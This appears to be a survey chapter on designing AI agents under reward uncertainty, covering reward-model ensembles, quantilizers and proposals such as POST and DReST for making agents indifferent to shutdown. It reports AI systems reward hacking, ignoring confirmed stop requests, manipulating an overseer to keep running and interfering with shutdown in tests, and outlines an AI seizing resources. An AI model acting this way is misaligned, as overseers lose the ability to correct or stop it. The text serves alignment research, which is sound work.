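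The coin is more useful to a company that runs 1,000 of these robots for customers who all want the same unknown thing. If every robot clears the desk, the total score will be either 10,000 or 0, which an REU agent with r(p) = p² values at 2,500. If every robot stacks the papers, the total is 4,000. If each robot tosses its own coin, about half the desks will be right whichever function is correct, and the same agent values this at about 4,900. Assigning 500 robots to each of the two tied actions is slightly better, because it guarantees 5,000. Copying a fixed tie-breaking rule into every robot is the worst of these policies for a cautious company, but a company that maximises expected reward would rank it equal to the coin tosses and the even split.

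### When one candidate uses bigger numbers

Doubling every score in the second function changes what the robot does, even though it does not change how that function ranks any two actions or lotteries.

| Action | First function | Second function, doubled | Average | Lowest | Largest regret | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the desk | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 2.5 |
| B: leave the papers | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
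| C: stack the papers | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Doubling the second function breaks the tie between A and B, and expected reward now selects B. Minimax regret switches from C to B. Under REU, B and C now tie at 5, and a coin flip between them would be worth only 4. The worst-case rule still selects C if the robot cannot randomise. If it can, it should now clear the desk with probability 2/3 and leave the papers with probability 1/3, which gives an expected score of 6.67 under both functions. Minimax regret with randomising reverses these probabilities. Both rules are cautious, but the doubling makes the robot clear the desk more often under the worst-case rule and less often under minimax regret.

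A tie between candidates therefore means little until they are on a common scale. One method is to rescale each function so that its scores run from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best. This restores the tie between A and B, but it makes the result depend on actions that the robot would never take. Suppose the robot could also spill coffee on the papers, which scores 0 under the first function and −10 under the original second one. This doubles the range of the second function's scores, so after rescaling, the difference between A and B is half a unit under that function but still a full unit under the first. The averages become 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so adding the option of spilling coffee breaks the tie and the robot clears the desk.

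A better method is to fix the scale with two outcomes whose values do not depend on which function is right, as the Celsius scale was fixed with the freezing and boiling points of water. For example, the designer might judge that wasting an hour of the owner's time is equally bad under both hypotheses about her desk, and that a day when the robot stays in its cupboard is neutral under both. Setting these outcomes to −10 and 0 under both functions gives the functions the same zero and unit. The designer still has to make a value judgement, that an hour matters as much to an owner who wants a clear desk as to one who wants her papers left alone. But this judgement is about what matters to the owner, whereas the choice between 10 and 20 points was arbitrary.

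### Planning against the worst sampled reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to make a robot cautious in situations its designer had not foreseen. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. If it follows her function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

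Their method treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It works as follows.

1. Consider many possible true reward functions. Each is a list of weights on features of the terrain.
2. For each one, work out how well it would score the behaviour that Alice's function produces on the training maps. Alice is more likely to have written her function if that score is high. In the model, the probability is proportional to exp(β × score), where a larger β means a more competent designer.
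3. Use Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible true function. The training maps had no lava, so a function that penalises lava and one that rewards it explain Alice's choice equally well.
4. Draw a sample of functions according to these probabilities, and take the path whose lowest score under any function in the sample is highest.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The paths of the robot that used their method touched lava less often than those of a robot that took Alice's function literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square, although the task became much harder if a program had first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. In another version, lava looked like the target to one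 sensor and like grass to the other. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward depended on, so it went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

These were proofs of concept from 2017, and their reward functions were weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the caution is also indiscriminate. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

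The robot can look for the worst case once for the whole path or separately at every step. Suppose a path crosses lava and then mud. One sampled function scores these −10 and +5, and another scores them +5 and −10. The whole path's worst case is −5, because it scores −5 under both functions. The step-by-step worst case is −20, because a different function can apply at each step. If a detour were worth −8, the robot would refuse it under the whole-path method and take it under the step-by-step method. The step-by-step method worked substantially better in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because each type of terrain need only be penalised by at least one sampled function, whereas the whole-path method needs a single function that penalises all the dangerous types.

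Worst-case planning also depends on where each function's zero is set. Expected reward gives the same ranking wherever the zero is, because adding a constant to every score under one function shifts all the averages equally. If the original desk scores are shifted so that stacking the papers scores 0 under both functions, each of the other two actions scores 6 under one function and −4 under the other, so the robot stacks the papers. If clearing the desk scores 0 under both functions instead, leaving the papers has a lowest score of −10 and stacking them −6, so the robot clears the desk. The robot chooses whichever action is set to zero unless another action scores higher under every candidate function.

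Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways to set the zero point of each reward function. The first gives the robot's starting position a score of 0 under every function, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second gives a score of 0 to the average behaviour on the training maps, so an unsure robot falls back on what it would have done there. The third adjusts each function for how much reward is available on the whole map. The second worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

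Minimax regret does not need the reward functions to share a zero point, because it only uses differences between scores under the same function. Its weakness is that adding an action can change how it ranks the others. If the robot can only clear the desk or stack the papers, clearing has a largest regret of 4 and stacking has 6, so it clears the desk. If it can also leave the papers alone, the largest regret for clearing rises to 10 while stacking stays at 6. The robot then stacks the papers, even though it doesn't choose the new action.

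### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model can learn to get high scores with answers that are no better, such as longer or more flattering ones. This is called reward hacking. One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat each as a candidate reward function.

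Comparisons show only differences in reward, so each reward model's zero is arbitrary. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) assumes that the true reward averages zero over the answers in the data for each prompt. It shifts each model's scores to match, then uses the lowest score any model gives each answer. This choice of zero is close to the training-map zero that worked best for the robot.

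The unit is less arbitrary but not obviously right. In the usual statistical model, a difference of 1 in reward between two answers means a judge prefers the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The unit therefore measures how consistently people choose, not how much the difference matters. If judges always notice a spelling mistake but often miss a dangerous error in medical advice, the spelling mistake will lower an answer's reward more than the dangerous error will.

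Developers also have to decide how to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules are versions of one formula. Coste and colleagues had introduced the three in earlier work, which found that the cautious ones reduced reward hacking. They score an answer by the average across the ensemble, by the lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of an answer's possible rewards to make it look worse, but pays a penalty for doing so. If β sets the size of the penalty, the answer's cautious score is:

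cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula gives the average when β is very large, because the adversary can do nothing, and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus (variance / 2β). To apply the formula to the desk, we treat the two candidate functions as an ensemble. Stacking the papers has a cautious score of 4 for every β, because both candidates give it a 4.

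| β | Cautious score of A or B | Average minus variance/2β | Choice by the cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.38 | 4.38 | A or B |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.50 | C |
| 2 | 1.37 | −1.25 | C |

The robot's choice changes when β is about 12. The last row shows a fault in the variance rule that Hahami and colleagues also describe. The rule scores clearing the desk at −1.25, although neither candidate reward function scores it below 0. They still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are too hard to estimate with few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

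Their argument is mathematical, and it helps the designer see what each rule assumes more than it gives a reason to prefer one. For simplicity, they set β equal to another constant in the training procedure, but they acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not match. They also use the formula to explain an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking the lowest score, which discards the information in the other members' scores, can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

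All three rules score each answer separately, before weighting it by the probability that the language model gives it. A coin flip between A and B is therefore worth only the average of their cautious scores. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, that average is 0, although the flip has an expected score of 5 under each candidate. An agent trained this way will never hedge between answers that different reward models score highly. This is probably what a developer wants when each user sees one answer, for the same reason that the owner of a single desk might prefer the pile.

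An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging ten models reduces the variance of the error to 0.55, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines when averaging evaluators helps, and concludes that estimating the shared risk requires information from outside the ensemble. If every reward model overrates long answers, two long answers can tie with high scores from every model, and no tie-breaking rule or penalty for disagreement will reveal the error.

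Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less, including several scoring layers on one shared network and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several models. The averaged model gives only one score per answer, so a cautious rule cannot use disagreement between scores.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) let the agent learn how to respond when members of an ensemble disagree, instead of fixing a rule in advance. They compare this to taking advice from a committee and learning from experience what to do when its members conflict. The ensemble represents uncertainty about the world in general, not just about rewards, but the same approach could work with reward models. It would need later feedback about which decisions turned out well, which the robot at the desk does not have. The paper also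 describes a simpler option, which is to fall back on a default action, such as stopping, when there is too much ambiguity.

### Spreading probability as insurance

RLHF has a second safeguard besides a cautious score. The developers penalise the new policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. A policy π gives each action a probability. If π₀ is the reference, the agent maximises:

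E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

If π₀ gives every action the same probability, the penalty encourages the agent to spread its choices, and the method is called entropy regularisation. In the desk example, with mean rewards of 5, 5 and 4 and β = 1, the robot clears the desk 42% of the time, leaves the papers 42% of the time and stacks them 16% of the time. The method treats tied actions equally, as a uniform draw would, but it does more than break ties. The robot sometimes stacks the papers even though the mean function ranks that action lower, which lowers its reward by 0.16 points on average.

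We can understand this cost as the price of insurance. Imagine an opponent who sees the robot's policy and then lowers the reward of each action by some amount Δ(a), which can be negative. The opponent has a limited budget: the average of exp(Δ(a)/β) under π₀ must not exceed 1. The penalised score then equals the worst the opponent can do:

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = lowest value of E[r − Δ] for any Δ within the budget

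The opponent's best response is Δ(a) = β × log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the reward of whatever the policy does more often than the reference.

| Policy, with β = 1 | Expected reward | Expected reward after the opponent's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always clear the desk | 5 | 3.90 |
| Toss a coin between clearing the desk and leaving the papers | 5 | 4.59 |
| The best penalised policy | 4.84 | 4.76 |

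Tossing a coin between the tied actions is worth 0.69 more to this robot than choosing either one. After the opponent's best response to the last policy, all three actions score 4.76, so the robot cannot do better by shifting probability from one to another.

Choosing at random protects the robot against an error in the score of any one action, whether or not the two candidate functions disagree about that action. The formula uses only the mean rewards, so the robot would choose just as evenly between two actions that both candidates scored at exactly 5. To respond to the disagreement as well, it can replace the mean rewards in the formula with Hahami and colleagues' cautious scores. With β = 5, this raises the chance that it stacks the papers from 29% to 39%.

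Marklund and colleagues warn against letting a capable agent fully optimise a fixed reward function, but they also prove that a constrained agent can do some good. Their reference policy is a uniform draw from all the policies that tie for best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. The KL penalty is infinite for any policy outside this set, so the constrained agent only shifts probability among tied policies. If some of the tied policies might really be better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some reward function and penalty strength will make the agent do better on average than the uniform draw. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a suitable reward function and penalty strength exist but does not help the designer find them.

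### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference on average, which still allows a large increase in the probability of one rare action. Quantilizers limit the increase for every action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced the idea, which came from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. The announcement gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

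*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines quantilization. The designer starts with a trusted distribution D, such as a record of what people have done in the same situation, and ranks the actions in it by the reward function. The agent keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of D, and samples one in proportion to its probability under D. The agent imitates people when q is 1, and takes the highest-ranked action that people ever take as q approaches 0.

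The agent takes no action more than 1/q times as often as people do. Suppose actions also have hidden costs c(a), which the reward function leaves out and which are never negative, and let k be their average under D. Writing Q(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a:

expected hidden cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = k/q

For example, suppose one person in 1,000 clears a desk by shredding the papers, at a hidden cost of 1,000, and nobody else causes any hidden cost. The average cost under D is then 1. If shredding produces the clearest desk, an agent that maximises reward will always do it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do it at most 1% of the time, so its expected hidden cost is at most 10. A policy with the same KL divergence from D as this quantilizer could shred the papers about 43% of the time.

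The bound does not depend on which reward function ranks the actions, so it holds at once for every candidate reward function, provided each one's hidden costs are never negative. It also holds in each candidate's own units. The designer needs a common scale to rank actions by their mean reward. Even without one, no candidate's expected cost will be more than 1/q times what it is when people act.

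The order of tied actions matters when the tie crosses the edge of the top fraction. Suppose people leave the papers alone 60% of the time, stack them 30% of the time and clear the desk 10% of the time, and let q be 0.5. Clearing the desk and leaving the papers tie for first place and together make up 70% of D, more than the 50% the agent samples from. Carey, following Taylor, lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily. If clearing the desk comes first, the agent does it 20% of the time. If leaving the papers comes first, the agent never clears the desk.

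The cost bound holds in both cases, but ordering tied actions arbitrarily can raise the hidden cost with no gain in reward. If every action tied, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would draw from whichever tenth of D came first on the list, and its hidden cost could be ten times that of imitation. It is safer to share the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to D. The robot would then clear the desk one time in seven, and an agent for which every action tied would imitate people.

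The designer chooses q by weighing extra reward against extra risk. Suppose rewards under D are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the top fraction q has an average reward of 100 − 50q. Subtracting the largest possible hidden loss, k/q, gives a guaranteed result of 100 − 50q − k/q. With k = 1, this is 49 for imitation (q = 1) and about 86 for the best value of q, which is about 0.14. At q = 0.01, it is slightly below zero. If k were 50 or more, imitation would have the best guarantee.

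Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if hidden costs can be arbitrarily large and hidden benefits cannot. Carey extends the analysis to other cases. If costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or maximising the reward. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee, since an agent that takes some actions less often than people do might lose a large hidden benefit. The result depends on randomising. When actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under D, so an agent that settles on one has no limit on its possible cost, even if it weighed reward against closeness to human behaviour when choosing.

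Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games in which the reward function was a poor guide to the real aim. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, it should move forward without falling but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, its reward was the game's score, but the true score deducted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing. In all three games, they had a better true score than agents that maximised the given reward. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, so it was a poor predictor of where the method would help. The agents only approximated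 the ideal procedure, because they had samples of human play and not the full distribution.

An agent does not always need a trusted record of human behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that observes a false reward in some states and chooses at random among states with high observed rewards. If most high rewards are genuine, a few corrupted states can do only limited damage. This guarantee can be much weaker if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between high-reward states.

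In a comment published by Forethought, a researcher says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For single answers, a developer can come close without special training by drawing n answers from a trusted model and keeping the one with the highest reward. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the expected hidden harm is at most n times what it would be under the trusted model. But an agent that takes many steps and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of 20 steps about a million times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. To keep the original bound, the agent has to rank and draw whole plans, which requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

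## Agent designs that depend on having no preference about shutdown

Quantilizers choose at random to limit the harm from a faulty reward function. Some designers instead want an agent to choose at random so that it won't resist when people try to turn it off.

An agent usually has a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goal, because it can get more done if it keeps running. A warehouse robot that scores a point for each parcel it sorts will score less if someone presses its off switch early. Rewarding the robot for shutting down may not solve this, because if the reward is too large, the robot will press the switch itself. Researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the switch, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well.

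Current models usually stop when told to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of coding agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across all seven models, the rate of failure to comply was 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model was 11.7%. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine but kept working, giving unfinished work as the reason.

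### Paying the agent to be indifferent

An early proposal, known as utility indifference, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as staying on. Stuart Armstrong suggested it in 2015, and Nate Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, discussed it in a paper the same year.

Suppose the warehouse robot gets 10 if it finishes its shift and 3 if the staff shut it down halfway. The correcting term adds 7 to the shutdown outcome. If p is the probability of shutdown, the robot's expected utility is:

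p × (3 + 7) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10

The probability of shutdown cancels out, so the robot gains nothing by guarding the off switch or by pressing it. But any small advantage or disadvantage breaks this exact tie. Suppose the radio link to the off switch slows the robot down slightly, and cutting the link would raise the value of a full shift to 10.1. The correcting term rises to 7.1 to keep the two outcomes equal, so cutting the link is worth 10.1 whatever the chance of shutdown, and the robot cuts it. If the link breaks by accident, the robot will not give up 0.1 of value to repair it, although Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair their own safety equipment.

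The robot also becomes indifferent to what happens if the staff shut it down. Putting down a heavy box before a likely shutdown might raise the value of being shut down from 3 to 5 but lower the value of continuing the shift by 0.1. The correcting term then shrinks to 4.9, so the robot's expected utility falls from 10 to 9.9 and it keeps holding the box.

The designer also has to get the correcting term exactly right. If it is 6.9 instead of 7, the robot will give up as much as 0.1 to escape a guaranteed shutdown, and if it is 7.1, the robot will give up as much as 0.1 to bring one about. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this kind of balance a knife edge. If an agent's preferences are complete and meet some other standard conditions, we can be sure it will neither resist nor seek shutdown only if it ranks the shorter and longer outcomes exactly equally.

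### A gap between short and long lives

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, made up of the situations it passes through and the actions it takes until it shuts down. He wants to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). This has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
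2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, a warehouse robot that satisfies POST might prefer sorting 50 parcels in a four-hour life to sorting 40, and sorting 100 parcels in an eight-hour life to sorting 80. But it has no preference between 50 parcels in four hours and 100, or even 1,000, in eight. This preferential gap is wider than the one between law and the clarinet, which a large enough pay rise would presumably close.

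Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This technical definition suits the problem because an agent that had a gap in its ranking but always took the longer trajectory would be just as hard to shut down as one that wanted to live longer. How an agent chooses when there is such a gap is therefore part of the safety design.

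The rules that protect an agent with gaps from money pumps could undermine this design. If the designer gave the robot a fixed score for every trajectory, the robot would have preferences about shutdown again. The agent could instead stick with the status quo, but Thornley points out that some choices have no obvious status quo. He would make the agent resolute. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, but he replies that a designer only needs an agent capable of choosing resolutely.

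### When the agent does not know how long it will run

If the robot chose at random between certain shutdown at noon and certain survival until evening, it would avoid the shutdown about half the time. Thornley's argument for safety instead concerns choices in which each length of survival has some chance whatever the agent does. He proves that POST and some further conditions together imply Neutrality, meaning that the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not change the probability of each length.

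In a test question from a later experiment, an agent is writing a speech for a mayor and might run for 60,000 or 110,000 steps. It can spend some effort making the longer run more likely, but the speech will then be worse.

| Option | Chance of the longer run | Score, shorter run | Score, longer run | Expected score | Expected score if the chances stayed at 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 40% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
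| Make the longer run more likely | 70% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

An agent that maximises its expected score interferes, because 6.5 is more than 6. A neutral agent treats the chances as fixed, so it considers only that interfering would lower its score by a point at either length.

Neutrality also fixes one of the faults of the correcting term. A neutral robot takes into account how well things go at every length it might run for, so it will put the heavy box down if shutdown is likely enough. But it would still cut the radio link if doing so helped it sort even one more parcel at every length. If cutting the link made no difference to its work, the robot would be indifferent and might cut it or not. The design therefore works only if resisting shutdown uses up something the agent needs for its work, such as time or computing power.

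### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training gives an agent no need to choose at random. If it always knows what state it is in, at least one of its best policies involves no randomness. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tested a reward function designed to deal with this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward for repeating a length. It cannot remember what it did in earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is:

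reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, k is the number of lengths available, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this round's length, and m is the most it could collect at that length. If the agent had chosen every length equally often, it would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times, so the exponent measures how overused this round's length is.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. Its rewards over four rounds are as follows.

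| Round | Always takes the long trajectory | Alternates between long and short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

An agent with no memory cannot alternate, so its best policy is to toss a fair coin in every round, which earns 4.01 on average. The coin's advantage over always choosing the same length grows with the number of rounds. Over 32 rounds, the coin earns about 32.7 and the fixed choice earns about 15.9. DReST thus gives the agent a positive reason to randomise.

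Dividing by m makes the agent's lack of preference robust. If someone adds a coin to the long trajectory, c and m rise together, so the best long trajectory is still worth the same as the best short one. Under Armstrong's proposal, the designer would have to adjust the correcting term.

### Results in simple games

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with DReST to collect coins on small grids. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two moves unless it steps on a button that gives it a third move. It can reach a coin worth 2 in two moves, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ideal DReST agent presses the button half the time, collecting the coin worth 4 when it does and the coin worth 2 when it doesn't.

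Cullen and colleagues used two measures. An agent's usefulness is the share of the available coin value that it collects, given the length it has chosen. Its neutrality score is the entropy of its choice of length, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. If P(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with length l, then:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

With two lengths, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin has a neutrality score of 1, one that chooses the same length 80% of the time scores 0.72, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. This score is more informative than Thornley's definition of preference. Under that definition, an agent that stays on 99 times out of 100 still counts as having no preference, although its neutrality score is only 0.08.

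Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen. The default agents got the ordinary reward for each coin. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
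| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality score of about 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length 79% of the time, so the agents learned to vary their lengths but not evenly. The rise in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The default agents had been more useful on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. If so, this benefit comes from randomness in general and might disappear with more varied training. The agents were also very simple and had no concept of shutdown.

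### Tests on language models

The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result from a short run, and a better and a worse result from a long run. The models then answered 500 new questions of this kind. They also answered 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, in which interfering with shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each run length.

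| Model | Neutrality score | Average chance of interfering | Questions where interfering was the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.009 | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.709 | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 23% | 0% |

The models' training did not include any questions with uncertain shutdown times, so this is evidence that the lack of preference carries over in the way Thornley's theory predicts. A general increase in randomness would not explain the result, because it would have moved the models' answers towards 50%. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could run for longer by influencing a human overseer. It did this 91% of the time with ordinary training and 47% with DReST.

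Still, a 30% chance of interfering is high for a safety measure. Given ten independent opportunities, Qwen would almost certainly interfere at least once. An operator could prevent nearly all of this interference by always taking the model's most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, but this would also remove the randomness that DReST instilled. Qwen now chooses long runs with 49% probability on average, so the operator would always get whichever length was slightly more probable, and the model would then have a preference by Thornley's definition.

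Further tests varied how interfering affected the score. When it had no effect, Qwen was close to indifferent, and when it raised the score at both lengths, Qwen tended to interfere, as a neutral agent should. Llama was reluctant to interfere even then. It seems to have learned simply to leave shutdown alone, which is safer in these questions but is not what the theory predicts. All the questions stated the scores and probabilities, whereas a working agent would have to estimate them. Biyani and colleagues' method could provide a more realistic test, but they have so far used it on existing models and not on any trained with DReST.

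### Is neutrality worth its cost?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that POST makes agents do their jobs badly, and that researchers have not shown the shutdown problem to be serious enough to justify this.

On performance, Thorstad objects that the usefulness score leaves out what the agent loses by stopping early. On the grid with the button, an agent that always presses it collects 4 and an ideal neutral agent collects 3 on average, yet both have perfect usefulness. If the further coin were worth 100, they would collect 100 and 51. With two possible lengths, the ideal neutral agent always gets at least half of what it could have had, but with ten lengths and value only in the longest, it would get a tenth. Thorstad compares the agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting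 that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley answers that a neutral agent will do its best for however long it may run, much as an ordinary agent would if it were certain it could not affect its own shutdown. On the mayor's speech, neutrality lowers the score by only half a point out of 6.5. The loss would be larger for an agent that has to work to keep itself running. If recharging takes ten minutes away from sorting parcels, and a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot will not recharge just to last longer. Its owner would have to have someone else plug it in. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the loss on tasks where the agent can affect how long it runs, so neither side has good figures yet.

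Thorstad also argues that the theorem behind the knife edge leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as a sign that continuing would do harm. To conclude that shutdown will be difficult when it matters most, one has to assume that the agent would ignore even an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thorstad thinks this assumption needs a separate argument, since an agent could fail to do everything people want and still heed such a warning.

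Thornley could accept the point about the dog. He presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers manage to make neither an agent that does what people want nor one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown. POST is supposed to work even if the agent cares only about making paperclips. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about how likely the first two defences are to fail. Thornley worries that developers may reward the wrong behaviour, that agents may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and that nobody can yet check what an agent has learned.

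Thorstad notes that the most thorough earlier experiment used a single harmless task, and that clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance to shutdown. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on a wider range of work, and some models still failed to comply after confirming that the request was genuine, which weakens the suggestion that clear instructions are enough. But most models complied nearly every time, some that chose to "defer" had agreed to stop, and no test involved a catastrophe.

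POST is useful as a third defence only if it is easier to instil than the other two. Thornley expects it to be, because the condition is simple and a trainer can easily see which length an agent has chosen. Nobody has yet compared POST with other safety training in unfamiliar situations. An agent that does not mind being shut down could also create other agents that do. A defender of the proposal concedes on the LessWrong page for *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that POST does not rule this out. But exact copies would also be neutral about shutdown, and the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people could probably notice and intervene.

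### Putting the stop instruction first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also use incomplete preferences, but in their design it is the person whose preferences are incomplete. In RLHF, people who compare two answers usually have to pick one, even if they cannot say which is better. Someone who cannot rank a pair may choose differently the next time she sees it, and the model then treats her as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues show that this may give the model less reason to defer to her, and they propose letting the model represent her preferences as incomplete.

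For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues want the robot to firmly prefer whatever the person tells it to do, whether that is shutting down or staying on. An ordinary penalty for disobedience is not enough, because a robot that loses 1,000 points for ignoring an instruction will still ignore it whenever finishing the task is worth over 1,000 points more than stopping. They therefore use lexicographic utilities, which give the instruction absolute priority and use the task only to break ties.

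A lexicographic robot could ignore its task, much as the delivery robot hardly ever considered noise. Suppose checking its microphone again makes it 0.001% less likely to miss a stop instruction. If the robot ranks actions by that probability first, it will keep checking and never sort a parcel. The designer can avoid this by dividing actions only into those that disobey an instruction the robot has received and those that do not. All the permitted actions then tie, and the robot chooses between them by how well they serve its task. But someone still has to teach the robot this priority, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to learn from people's choices.

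Absolute priority also makes it more important to know who gave the instruction. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working, and gave the models no way to check a signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which had often ignored genuine requests, never stopped.

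## Training AI systems to have a chosen attitude to risk

POST gives an AI system unusual preferences about how long it runs. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose a more conventional safeguard. Developers would train systems so that resources such as money and computing time have diminishing marginal utility for them, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to the system than the one before.

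The safeguard is meant for systems that turn out to have the wrong goals. Suppose a system cares only about making paperclips, values every dollar equally because each one buys another paperclip, and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything in the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation more attractive than trying to seize it all. If the system were cautious enough, they could buy its cooperation for a few hundred dollars.

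### A utility function that levels off

Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α determines how cautious it is. If wealth is in dollars and α is 0.01, each extra dollar adds about 1% less utility than the last. The first $100 raises the system's utility from 0 to 0.63, a total of $394 raises it to 0.98, and no amount raises it above 1.

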